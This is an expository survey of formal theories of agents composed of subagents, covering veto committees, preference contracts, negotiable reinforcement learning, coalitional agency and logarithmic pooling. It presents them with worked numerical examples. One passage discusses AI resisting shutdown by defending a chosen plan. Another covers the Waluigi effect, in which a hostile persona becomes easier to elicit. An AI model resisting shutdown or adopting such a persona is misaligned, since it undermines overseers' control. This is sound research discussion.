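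One commenter replied that this example overlooks what linear utility implies. Someone who cares only about the expected amount of cake doesn't mind getting nothing half the time if she gets enough the other half. If the same ingredients make three cakes for Alice or two for Bob on half of all days, and two for Alice or three for Bob on the rest, splitting them evenly gives each an average of 1.25 cakes a day. A maximiser with equal weights gives all the ingredients to whoever gets three cakes from them, so each averages 1.5. If extra cake matters less the more one has, maximising a weighted sum still leads to sharing. With equal weights and utilities equal to the square root of each share, the sum is about 1.41 for an even split and 1 if either of them gets everything.

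Another commenter argued more generally that two merging agents should reject any arrangement if another would be better for both. Every arrangement that passes this test maximises some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, though the agents may need a coin toss to choose between several that do.

Ngo accepts much of this but thinks it depends on idealised bargaining. Alice can gain by exaggerating how hard it is to supply her with cake, and once Bob learns that he will get no more, he has no reason to stay. One proposed remedy is for two machines to build their replacement together, check each other's work, and then hand over their resources to it. Ngo replies that a machine could first rewrite itself to be furious without cake, which would make its exaggerated demands sincere. It would gain from this as Schelling's buyer gained from his bet. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't address these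 difficulties, because it constrains what the group may want but not how its members reach or keep an agreement.

### A committee that moves only when nobody objects

A group can also leave its members' disagreements unresolved. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a committee that owns a pizza and changes it only by unanimous agreement. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms:

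| | first member | second member |
|---|---|---|
| plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee will swap plain cheese for anything else, and either topping for both. It refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are therefore *incomplete*, meaning it neither ranks the two nor judges them equally good. If it judged them equally good, a small discount would persuade it to switch. But a committee with pepperoni turns down the mushroom pizza unless the discount is large enough to satisfy the first member.

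A veto gives each member options like those Alice and Bob have with their button. Either member can guarantee that the pizza stays as it is, but changing it requires both.

Wentworth's case for the committee starts from a common argument that rational agents must maximise utility. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, with less money. The committee has no such cycle, even though it has no utility function. Each change leaves no member worse off, so if the members value money, no series of changes can bring the committee back to its first pizza with less money. Wentworth concludes that avoiding exploitation doesn't require a single utility function.

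The model also works for any preferences without cycles over finitely many options. We can always find utility functions such that the committee prefers B to A exactly when every function gives B higher utility. For each pair the committee does not rank, we include one member who prefers the first option and another who prefers the second. The smallest number of members that works is the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is two for the four pizzas.

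*Why Subagents?* leaves uncertainty as an open problem, though part of the mathematics already existed. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and obtained preferences represented by a convex set of expected utilities. Wentworth conjectures that any system that cannot be exploited can be modelled as a committee of expected utility maximisers, even if its preferences depend on its history.

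Keeping the status quo is important for such systems. Wentworth gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he came from Washington, but Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. We can remove the apparent inconsistency by treating "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't swap one for the other, so he needs no preference between them. Similarly, a financial market's choices depend on how past trades distributed wealth among its traders, who will not spontaneously redistribute it. Wentworth suggests that the human mind may also resemble a committee.

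That is a hypothesis about people and does not follow from the mathematics. Commenters point out that an agent may fail to rank two options because it lacks information or time to think. They also note that a set of utility functions can describe an agent's choices even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to any one of those functions.

### A contract to give up the vetoes

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee whose members hold vetoes misses gains they could secure by contract. Wentworth and Lorell credit the idea to Nate Soares.

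Suppose a committee will receive one of two equally likely offers, and that refusing leaves both members with 0:

| | first member | second member |
|---|---|---|
| first offer | 3 | −1 |
| second offer | −1 | 3 |

One member will veto whichever offer arrives, so both get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects ½·3 − ½·1 = 1. The committee then acts as if it were maximising wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂, for any w between 1/4 and 3/4.

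The agreement has to bind whichever member an offer harms, since the second member would rather veto the first offer when it arrives. A member who gave up her veto alone would expect −0.5, because the committee would accept only the offer that harms her. She gains 1.5 from the other member's promise. As with the discarded steering wheel, the commitment benefits her because of what someone else does in return.

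Wentworth and Lorell's own example needs only the members' rankings, although they give numbers. John and David share a pizza:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| cheese | 0 | 0 |
| mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can agree that John will allow the first change and David the second, which together take them from mushroom to pepperoni.

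If one of these opportunities is more common than the other, they may have to randomise. Suppose that on 20 of a hundred evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 40 they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John gives up his veto completely, and David gives up his with probability 1/2. On average they gain 20 anchovy pizzas and lose 20, so the net effect is that 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

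Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if there are options A, B and C such that the agent prefers B to A but does not rank C against either. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They argue that a contract of this kind can always improve strongly incomplete preferences. If no such triple exists, two options that are both unranked against a third are also unranked against each other. The options therefore fall into ranked groups, with no preference within a group, and numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function. So a committee that has made every worthwhile contract is a utility maximiser.

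The two offers worth (3, −1) and (−1, 3) meet this definition only if we count lotteries as options. The committee does not rank any of the three final outcomes against each other. But an even chance of the two offers is worth (1, 1), which both members prefer to (0, 0), and the committee does not rank either offer against (1, 1) or (0, 0). This contract depends on how much the members gain and lose, whereas the pizza contract depends only on the order of their preferences.

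Wentworth and Lorell also conclude that either a market already acts like a single maximiser or someone could make money by improving it. If traders are leaving such gains unclaimed, a broker could arrange the contracts and take a share.

### What the contract assumes

The members need compatible beliefs. If the first offer has probability q, accepting whichever offer comes is worth 4q − 1 to the first member and 3 − 4q to the second, so both gain only if q lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose each member thinks her favourite offer is unlikely. The first thinks q is 0.2 and the second thinks it is 0.8, so each expects −0.2. Randomising doesn't help, because each expects to gain only if the committee accepts the other's favourite offer less often than her own. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make agreement possible. If the winner can pay the loser 2 units of utility,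 every accepted offer is worth 1 to both, whatever they believe about q.

Subagents must also be able to reach a contract and enforce it. One commenter cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that buyers and sellers with private valuations may miss some worthwhile trades. Another imagines two castaways and a rescue boat with room for one. A coin toss would give each an even chance of rescue, but the loser would then have nothing to lose by fighting for the place.

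Wentworth and Lorell point out an inconsistency in their own argument. Their committee members look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade they compare only the pizza they have with the one on offer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley bases his reply on this inconsistency. An agent that looks ahead can swap mushroom for anchovy because it knows it can then swap anchovy for pepperoni. It needs no contract, and its preferences can stay incomplete. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it will never know it could have had it, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell's argument still holds if someone with foresight designs an agent without it, or if evolution plays the designer's role, as they suggest.

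Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves formal versions of this kind of reply. He calls an agent *invulnerable* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from its current position and follows any one of them that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. He proves that the rule makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable, whether they are naive, sophisticated or resolute choosers. For naive choosers under uncertainty, the proof also assumes that an event's probability does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

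To see the effect, let a single agent evaluate the two offers by both utility functions at once. It has four plans:

| plan | first function | second function |
|---|---|---|
| refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| accept either | 1 | 1 |

Accepting either offer is better than refusing both, so the rule excludes only the plan of refusing both. The agent may choose arbitrarily among the other three plans. It avoids the committee's loss without having to rank all its options.

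In an exchange under Petersen's post, Wentworth objects that the agent's preferences are complete in practice once it has picked a plan. If it accepts only the first offer, it behaves like a maximiser that gives the first function a weight above 3/4. Petersen answers that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it. A mule that cannot compare hay with water still has to walk towards one of them. We can predict where it will end up by seeing which way it walks, but it might just as well have gone the other way.

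The dispute matters to them because Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that do not resist being switched off. A system with no preference between earlier and later shutdown would have no reason to spend resources influencing the switch. Wentworth fears that it would pick a plan at the start, perhaps one in which nobody presses the switch, and then defend that plan. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this, but they did not settle the question.

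Options that the agent did not foresee can restrict it further. Suppose it turns down pepperoni for anchovy and is then unexpectedly offered mushroom in exchange for the anchovy. It does not rank anchovy against mushroom, but it now has to keep the anchovy, because it could have had pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom. Petersen shows that such restrictions are limited when the options divide into classes, with every pair ranked inside a class and no pair ranked across classes. The agent can then always choose among the best options of the different classes. This result does not apply to John and David's full menu, because they rank sausage against both anchovy and mushroom but do not rank anchovy against mushroom.

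A single agent may also have to regard the pizza contract as an improvement. On any given evening, the contract replaces mushroom with anchovy or anchovy with pepperoni, and the agent ranks neither pair. Over all the evenings, it leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and shifts some of the chance of mushroom to pepperoni. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) discusses cases with this structure. Under one principle, *Statewise Maximality*, an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to turn out worse than the alternative, so the agent may keep its vetoes. Another principle, *Stochastic Dominance*, depends only on the overall chances and requires the agent to prefer the contract. Francis and Gustafsson defend Stochastic Dominance, and if they are right, the case for the contract doesn't depend on the agent having members who sign it.

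### Members who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what two people should want from a machine that will act for both of them if they disagree about the facts as well as about what is good. He calls a policy *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for both, each judging by her own beliefs. He shows that these are exactly the policies that maximise

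w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂]

for some weights, where E₁ is an expectation under the first person's beliefs and E₂ one under the second's.

Suppose the machine makes one observation before it acts. We can split each expectation according to what the machine might observe, which turns the sum into

Σ (w₁P₁(o)·E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)·E₂[u₂ | o]),

with one term for each possible observation o. The machine can choose its action separately in each case, so after observing o it should maximise that one term. The members' weights are now w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o). The machine has multiplied each person's weight by the probability that she gave to what happened. If the weights were equal and the two people had given the event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the new weights are 0.4 and 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling. Over a series of observations, control shifts towards whoever predicts better.

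Critch's example is another cake, which a robot will divide between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If they start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weighted sums are:

| | weights 0.9 and 0.1 | weights still equal |
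|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | 27 | 15 |
| half each | 20 | 20 |
| all to Bob | 3 | 15 |

With shifting weights, the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Before they know the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With fixed equal weights, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and each expects 20. Critch proves that every policy with fixed weights is worse than the shifting one for at least one of them.

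The policy is in effect a bet on the colour. It gives Alice more influence when the cake looks red because both agreed to those terms when each expected to win, not because good predictors deserve to get their way. Bob would then like to withdraw, so the policy works only if he can no longer change the machine. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the two probabilities would cancel, the weights would stay fixed, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

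One can still describe the machine as a single maximiser that acts as though an unseen coin had settled whose beliefs and utility function are correct, Alice's or Bob's. It treats each observation as evidence about how the coin landed, and so about whose values to serve. Unlike the methods for pooling probabilities, the machine never combines the two people's beliefs into one distribution.

Critch assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had tested the sensor and Alice had not, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him. Pareto optimality also permits a policy that serves only Alice, so it doesn't settle what Bob should accept. The theorem also doesn't give either of them a reason to report their beliefs and utilities honestly.

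### Bargaining over how to decide

Honesty and trust are central to Ngo's alternative, *coalitional agency*, which treats an agent as a coalition of subagents that cooperate and compete. The subagents bargain over procedures for making decisions rather than over outcomes, because they cannot foresee every decision they will face. Ideally, they choose a procedure that economists call *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each subagent does best by following it.

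Ngo suggests dividing a cake by having one member cut and the other choose. Alice can guarantee herself half by her own standards if she cuts evenly, and Bob can guarantee himself half by choosing the piece he likes more. A weighted sum that favours Alice doesn't guarantee Bob anything. But cutting and choosing can still give members a reason to act strategically. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla, Alice likes both equally, and Bob wants only chocolate. If Alice knows this, she can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and she gets almost three-quarters of the cake.

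Other procedures on Ngo's list include giving each member sole charge of one type of decision and letting one member choose who will decide. For conflicts of value he favours a *random ballot*, which picks one vote at random and follows it. With the utilities in Critch's example, if Alice and Bob each vote to get the whole cake, each has an expected utility of 15. Both gain by switching their votes to an even split, which gives each 20. However, members may open with extreme demands to win larger concessions.

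Ngo wants to apply the same ideas inside a single mind. He defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. A subagent might be a whole ideology, or only the beliefs and desires about one object if the standard of consistency is strict. The subagents would form joint predictions by trading in a market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. We could then call the market's prices the agent's beliefs and the results of the votes its goals. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo holds that conflicts within one type of agent often recur in other types and at other scales, and he assumes that bargaining between goals can affect how those goals develop.

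Commenters question whether coalitions are needed and whether agents are alike at every scale. One argues that an ordinary agent could decide to listen to others and act as their coalition would, so the theory of individual choice would be enough. Ngo compares this to replacing companies with a web of separate contracts between individuals, which is possible in principle but hides how companies behave. Another commenter observes that the parts of one animal survive or die together, so evolution gives them much stronger reasons to cooperate than it gives the members of a group. A theory that applies equally at every scale would leave out this difference.

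The objection from efficiency also returns, since dividing responsibility can leave everyone worse off than a single plan would. Ngo answers with the example of a married couple who each make some decisions without consulting the other. Their choices may clash, and one spouse could prevent this by deciding everything with both people's interests in mind. But the other would have to give up all power to object and trust that their interests would still be considered. Ngo therefore rejects Pareto optimality as the test of rationality when members cannot secure such trust. This is a reasonable case for dividing power, but it does not identify which procedure the couple should use.

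Ngo conjectures that ideal bargaining over procedures would often lead to something like his combination of markets, auctions and votes. He cites Critch's result as support, because members who bet their influence on their predictions resemble traders in a market. This support is limited, because Critch assumes that the members know each other's beliefs when he derives the bets, and leaves incentive compatibility unsolved. Ngo calls his work vague and tentative. He has not proved that the bargaining converges, and he gives no exact threshold for when a cluster of beliefs and goals counts as a subagent. There is also no general proof of the contract argument for members who look ahead, learn as they go and start with different beliefs.

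## Subagents as probability distributions

When the members of a group vote or sign a contract, the result is a decision or a document, which, unlike the members, has no beliefs or goals. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, first requires that a theory of agents made of agents use the same type of object at every level. If a department is an agent in the same sense as the people in it, then the method that combines people into departments can also combine departments into companies. Kulveit calls such a theory *scale-free*.

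He also wants the theory to represent beliefs and goals, and to describe relations between levels. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, and a cult may gain agency by taking it from its members. Cartesian frames meet the first demand, since a player and her team are both frames. But in Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit points out that frames have no goals, so they cannot represent what the company wants.

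He is more hopeful about *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to make its predictions come true. If someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea but isn't, she can correct the error by changing the prediction or picking up the cup. Some predictions, such as that her body temperature will be normal, never change, so she can correct errors in them only by acting. These "fixed priors" function as goals, which makes beliefs and goals the same type of thing.

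*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical theory of composition. It models an agent as a probability distribution Pᵢ over a finite set of outcomes, each with positive probability. The agent's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so it prefers outcomes to which it assigns higher probability, and its behaviour is a random draw from Pᵢ. A group of agents is also a distribution over the same outcomes, as Kulveit's first demand requires.

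### Two ways to pool

Let the members have weights βᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. The *linear pool* averages their probabilities:

P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o).

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies them:

P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Sampling from the linear pool is the same as picking one member at random, with the weights as probabilities, and letting that member decide. The logarithmic pool takes Harsanyi's weighted sum of the members' utilities, log Pᵢ, and converts the result back into a distribution.

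Linear and logarithmic pools differ most when a member considers an outcome very unlikely. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of two members with probabilities (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about (0.03, 0.97) and the linear pool is about (0.25, 0.75). Under logarithmic pooling, a member can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a tiny probability.

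### Who gains from joining

To measure whether a member benefits from the group, Lee and colleagues define its *welfare gap* as

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the member's expected utility if the outcome comes from the pool, and the second is its expected utility if the outcome comes from its own distribution. The member benefits from joining when Δᵢ is positive.

Take two members with equal weights and two outcomes, and use natural logarithms:

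| | A | B | welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| first member | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| second member | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.08 |
| logarithmic pool | 0.79 | 0.21 | |

Both members prefer A. The pool gives A a higher probability than the second member's distribution does, but a lower one than the first member's, so the second member gains and the first loses.

Some member always loses when there are only two outcomes, unless all the members are identical. If x is the pool's probability of A and xᵢ is the member's, the gap simplifies to

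Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ)·log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

A member that prefers one outcome, A or B, gains only if the pool gives that outcome a higher probability than the member does. The pool's log odds are a weighted average of the members' log odds, so the pool is always less extreme than its most extreme member, and that member loses. If two members prefer different outcomes, both lose.

With a third outcome, everyone can gain:

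| | first member's outcome | second member's outcome | shared outcome | welfare gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first member | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.699 | +0.086 |
| second member | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.699 | +0.086 |
| logarithmic pool | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 | |

Each member likes the shared outcome best, its own private outcome second, and the other member's private outcome far less. Each nearly vetoes the other's private outcome, so most of the probability moves to the shared one. Each member accepts a 2.4 per cent chance of its worst outcome to raise the chance of its best from about 70 to 95 per cent.

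Lee and colleagues use the same pattern to prove that, with at least three outcomes, there are groups of every size from two upwards in which all members strictly gain. They can also construct such a group for any weights, as long as no member has all the weight. Once the distributions are fixed, though, whether everyone gains depends on the weights. In the example, both members gain only if the first member's weight is between about 0.42 and 0.58.

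Under linear pooling, the same two members would both lose about 0.85, because each would face a 15 per cent chance of its worst outcome. The reason why linear pooling can never benefit everyone is clearest if we rewrite the gap as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ).

Here H is *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far the pool departs from the member's distribution and is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the pool is more concentrated than its own distribution. A linear pool of different distributions always has higher entropy than its members on average, so the weighted average of the gaps is negative and at least one member loses. A logarithmic pool can be more concentrated than every member, as in the three-outcome example.

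### Splitting an agent into parts

Since groups and members are both distributions, we can also split an agent P into parts. With two equal weights, one part can be any distribution Q and the other proportional to P²/Q, so that their logarithmic pool is P. For example, if P is (0.6, 0.4) and Q is (0.9, 0.1), the other part is (0.2, 0.8). An agent that mildly prefers A can therefore be the pool of one part that strongly prefers A and another that strongly prefers B.

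Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be split into any number of distinct parts, even when some of the parts are fixed in advance, because the rest can be chosen to compensate. Any agent can be part of any other, so membership alone means almost nothing. The pooling theory therefore has to use the welfare gap to separate real coalitions from arbitrary factorisations. Under Garrabrant's definition, by contrast, a subagent cannot guarantee anything that its superagent cannot.

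The theory does allow repeated composition. If we replace a member with parts that pool to its distribution, and divide its weight among them in the proportions used for that pooling, the group's pool stays the same. In the two-outcome example, we can replace the second member, (0.6, 0.4), with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), each with a weight of 1/4. A's pooled probability is still 0.79.

Although the pooled distribution is scale-free, a member can benefit from the group while its parts do not. The second member gained 0.08 from joining, but the two parts that replace it have gaps of −0.25 and −0.81. Lee and colleagues compare this to a person who fits well into a productive group although her desire to sleep does not. They prove that even a group in which every member gains can include a member with a part that loses.

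Exact copies avoid the problem because each has the same gap as the original. Slightly different copies of a member that strictly gains also gain, because the gap changes continuously. But splitting an arbitrary agent into near-copies of itself does not in general produce a group whose members all gain. When the parts differ only slightly from the parent, each part's gap is roughly its entropy minus the parent's, and the weighted average of these entropy differences is zero to first order. Some part must therefore lose, except in special cases where all the first-order changes are zero.

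Some agents cannot form a mutually beneficial group, whatever their weights. Let three members have the distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). With equal weights the pool is uniform, and each member loses 0.97. Other weights can make one outcome more likely, but if every weight is positive, the pool gives each member's favourite outcome a probability below 0.8, so all three lose. Lee and colleagues prove a weaker but general result: for any number of members, there are distributions for which at least one member always loses. However, if an agent can be split into parts that all strictly gain, so can every agent with a close enough distribution.

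### Compared with what?

A member with a positive gap might still choose not to join. The first member in the three-outcome example gains 0.086 from the pool, but by its own utility it would gain 0.26 if the shared outcome were certain. If it could choose its distribution, it would put almost all the probability on that outcome and wouldn't need a partner.

The impossibility result for two outcomes has the same limitation. Both members of the first group prefer A, so agreeing on A would benefit both, the first by 0.22 and the second by 0.16. Pooling their distributions cannot produce this agreement. The theorem therefore rules out mutual gains from pooling, but not from every form of cooperation.

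An agent might sample from Pᵢ instead of always choosing its favourite outcome because it also values variety. If it adds the entropy H(Q) to the expected utility of a distribution Q, the total is −KL(Q‖Pᵢ), which is highest when Q equals Pᵢ. The agent's own distribution is then already the best possible, so joining a different pool makes it worse off. The mutual gains from pooling disappear because they came entirely from the pool's lower entropy. The logarithmic pool is still a natural compromise, because it minimises the weighted average of the agents' losses, KL(Q‖Pᵢ).

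The comparison makes more sense if the members can't choose their distributions. A tendency inside a neural network might produce Pᵢ when it acts alone. The gap then measures whether the whole network produces outcomes that the tendency rates more highly. For people or companies, the relevant alternative is what would happen if they failed to agree, and none of them could expect to dictate that outcome.

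Suppose that without an agreement, a fair coin would decide which of the two members' distributions to use in the first example. The result is the linear pool, under which their gaps are −0.33 and +0.06. The logarithmic pool raises the gaps to −0.25 and +0.08, so both members would prefer it to the coin. Whether everyone benefits can therefore depend on the baseline, even with only two outcomes.

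Members may also have a reason to misstate their distributions. If the first member reports (0.99, 0.01) instead of (0.9, 0.1), the pool's probability of A rises to 0.92, and the member's loss of 0.25 becomes a gain of 0.05. The definition of the logarithmic pool assumes honest reports, much as a weighted sum of utilities does.

Kulveit observes that cult members approve of what they do, so describing them by their present utility functions hides what is wrong. The welfare gap has the same weakness. If a group changes all its members' distributions to match the pool, every gap becomes zero, however much each member would have lost by its original standards. Detecting the loss would require comparing the pool with what the members wanted before they joined, but the theory does not describe how members change.

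### Is log P what an agent wants?

A person can expect rain without wanting it, but a single probability distribution does not distinguish predictions from desires. Active inference separates ordinary predictions from fixed priors. Lee and colleagues start with separate belief and welfare functions, but set welfare equal to log Pᵢ for their main results.

The impossibility result for two outcomes depends on this step. Suppose one agent thinks A has a probability of 0.9 but wants B, and another thinks B has a probability of 0.9 but wants A. Their logarithmic pool is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the probability of each agent's preferred outcome from 0.1 to 0.5. So if utilities are separate from probabilities, both agents can gain even with only two outcomes.

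Lee and colleagues justify log P by pointing out that most neural networks, including language models, learn by maximising the log-probability of their training data. But a network can learn to predict text well without coming to prefer the text it finds most predictable. Training changes the distribution to fit fixed data, whereas the welfare gap keeps Pᵢ fixed and rates some outcomes as better than others.

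Forecasters use the same formula for a different reason. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts each check under a different bed and find nothing. The logarithmic pool of their forecasts gives each bed a probability of about 2.7 per cent and the remaining possibility 94.6 per cent, which is sensible because each expert has ruled out something the other has not. The same work also cites evidence that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence. The numbers in the three-outcome example have almost the same pattern, but there they represent two agents that dislike each other's private outcomes. The forecasting results support using the pool to combine information, but they don't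 show that it combines desires fairly.

The weights raise a similar issue. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) discusses choosing them to maximise the pool's entropy or to minimise its divergence from the individual distributions, and learning them from data. These are reasonable methods for a statistician, but they don't replace bargaining between members with conflicting interests.

Log P also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose an agent gives cake a probability of 0.6 and pie 0.4, so it prefers cake. If we distinguish chocolate cake from lemon cake and the agent gives each 0.3, pie becomes its favourite outcome, although nothing about the agent has changed. An ordinary utility function can rank both cakes above pie, but log P cannot, because the probabilities of the two cakes must add up to 0.6.

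The gains from joining also depend on how the outcomes are described. If we merge the two private outcomes in the three-outcome example into one called "not shared", both members have the distribution (0.301, 0.699), so their pool is the same distribution and neither gains anything. If we pool first and merge afterwards, "not shared" has a probability of 0.047 instead of 0.699. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) discusses consistency properties that require an operation to give the same result whether it is done before or after pooling. For merging outcomes, linear pooling has this property but logarithmic pooling does not.

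It is also unclear whether every distribution should count as an agent. Under the definition, a fair coin is an agent that likes both sides equally. Kulveit's working test is whether attributing beliefs and goals to a system helps to predict it. A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* proposes a stricter formal test, in which a group has "collective intent" only if its joint choice is the unique best one for some beliefs and utility function. Two players who each toss a coin can pass this test individually, because each may believe that the other's move depends on its own, but they fail as a pair because their random result is an average of definite results and so is never better than all of them. The pooling theory would accept both players and the pair as agents. The unsigned *Notes on Compositional Agency* report that Ngo himself has suggested a stricter criterion, under which a part counts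 as a subagent only if it is aware of its situation and responds to it strategically. A distribution over outcomes does not represent such awareness.

### Actions and time

Unlike a Cartesian frame, a distribution over outcomes does not separate the agent's choices from the environment's, so the theory cannot represent what a member can do or prevent others from doing. It also has no direct counterpart to a promise, because every distribution gives every outcome a positive probability, and removing an outcome would change the outcome set for everyone.

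*As One and Many* (2024) follows active inference more closely. It describes how a group of active-inference agents can be a larger agent with its own model of the world, provided that the group maintains a *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary that separates it from its surroundings. Here too, the whole and its parts are the same type of object, but the account also includes an environment, which a pool of distributions lacks.

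Lee and colleagues also leave out time, analysing one step with everything that has already happened held fixed. However, according to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), if a group uses a logarithmic pool whose weights add up to 1, it gets the same result whether its members update on shared evidence and then pool, or pool first and then update. This is because the evidence multiplies each member's probability of an outcome by the same factor, and the weighted product contains that factor exactly once.

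Unlike the weights in Critch's policy, these do not shift towards the better predictor as the group learns. Learning can still end a mutually beneficial arrangement. Suppose the members in the three-outcome example learn that the first member's private outcome cannot happen. Only two outcomes remain, and the members' distributions differ, so at least one member must lose. The first member's gap falls from +0.09 to −0.15, while the second member's rises to +0.23. A theory of lasting coalitions would have to cover whether the first member may then leave, and what it could do after leaving.

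Language models fit the single-step theory better than people do. At each step, the model selects the next piece of text, which is both its action and the outcome. Many networks also add scores before converting them into probabilities, which is equivalent to logarithmic pooling.

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to adopt a helpful persona can make a hostile one easier to bring out. They prove that if the helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, opposed components must also gain weight, unless other components similar to the helpful one lose weight. They present the result as a theoretical baseline and caution that "persona" is only a heuristic name for a component of the probability model, which may not correspond to any identifiable mechanism in a trained network.
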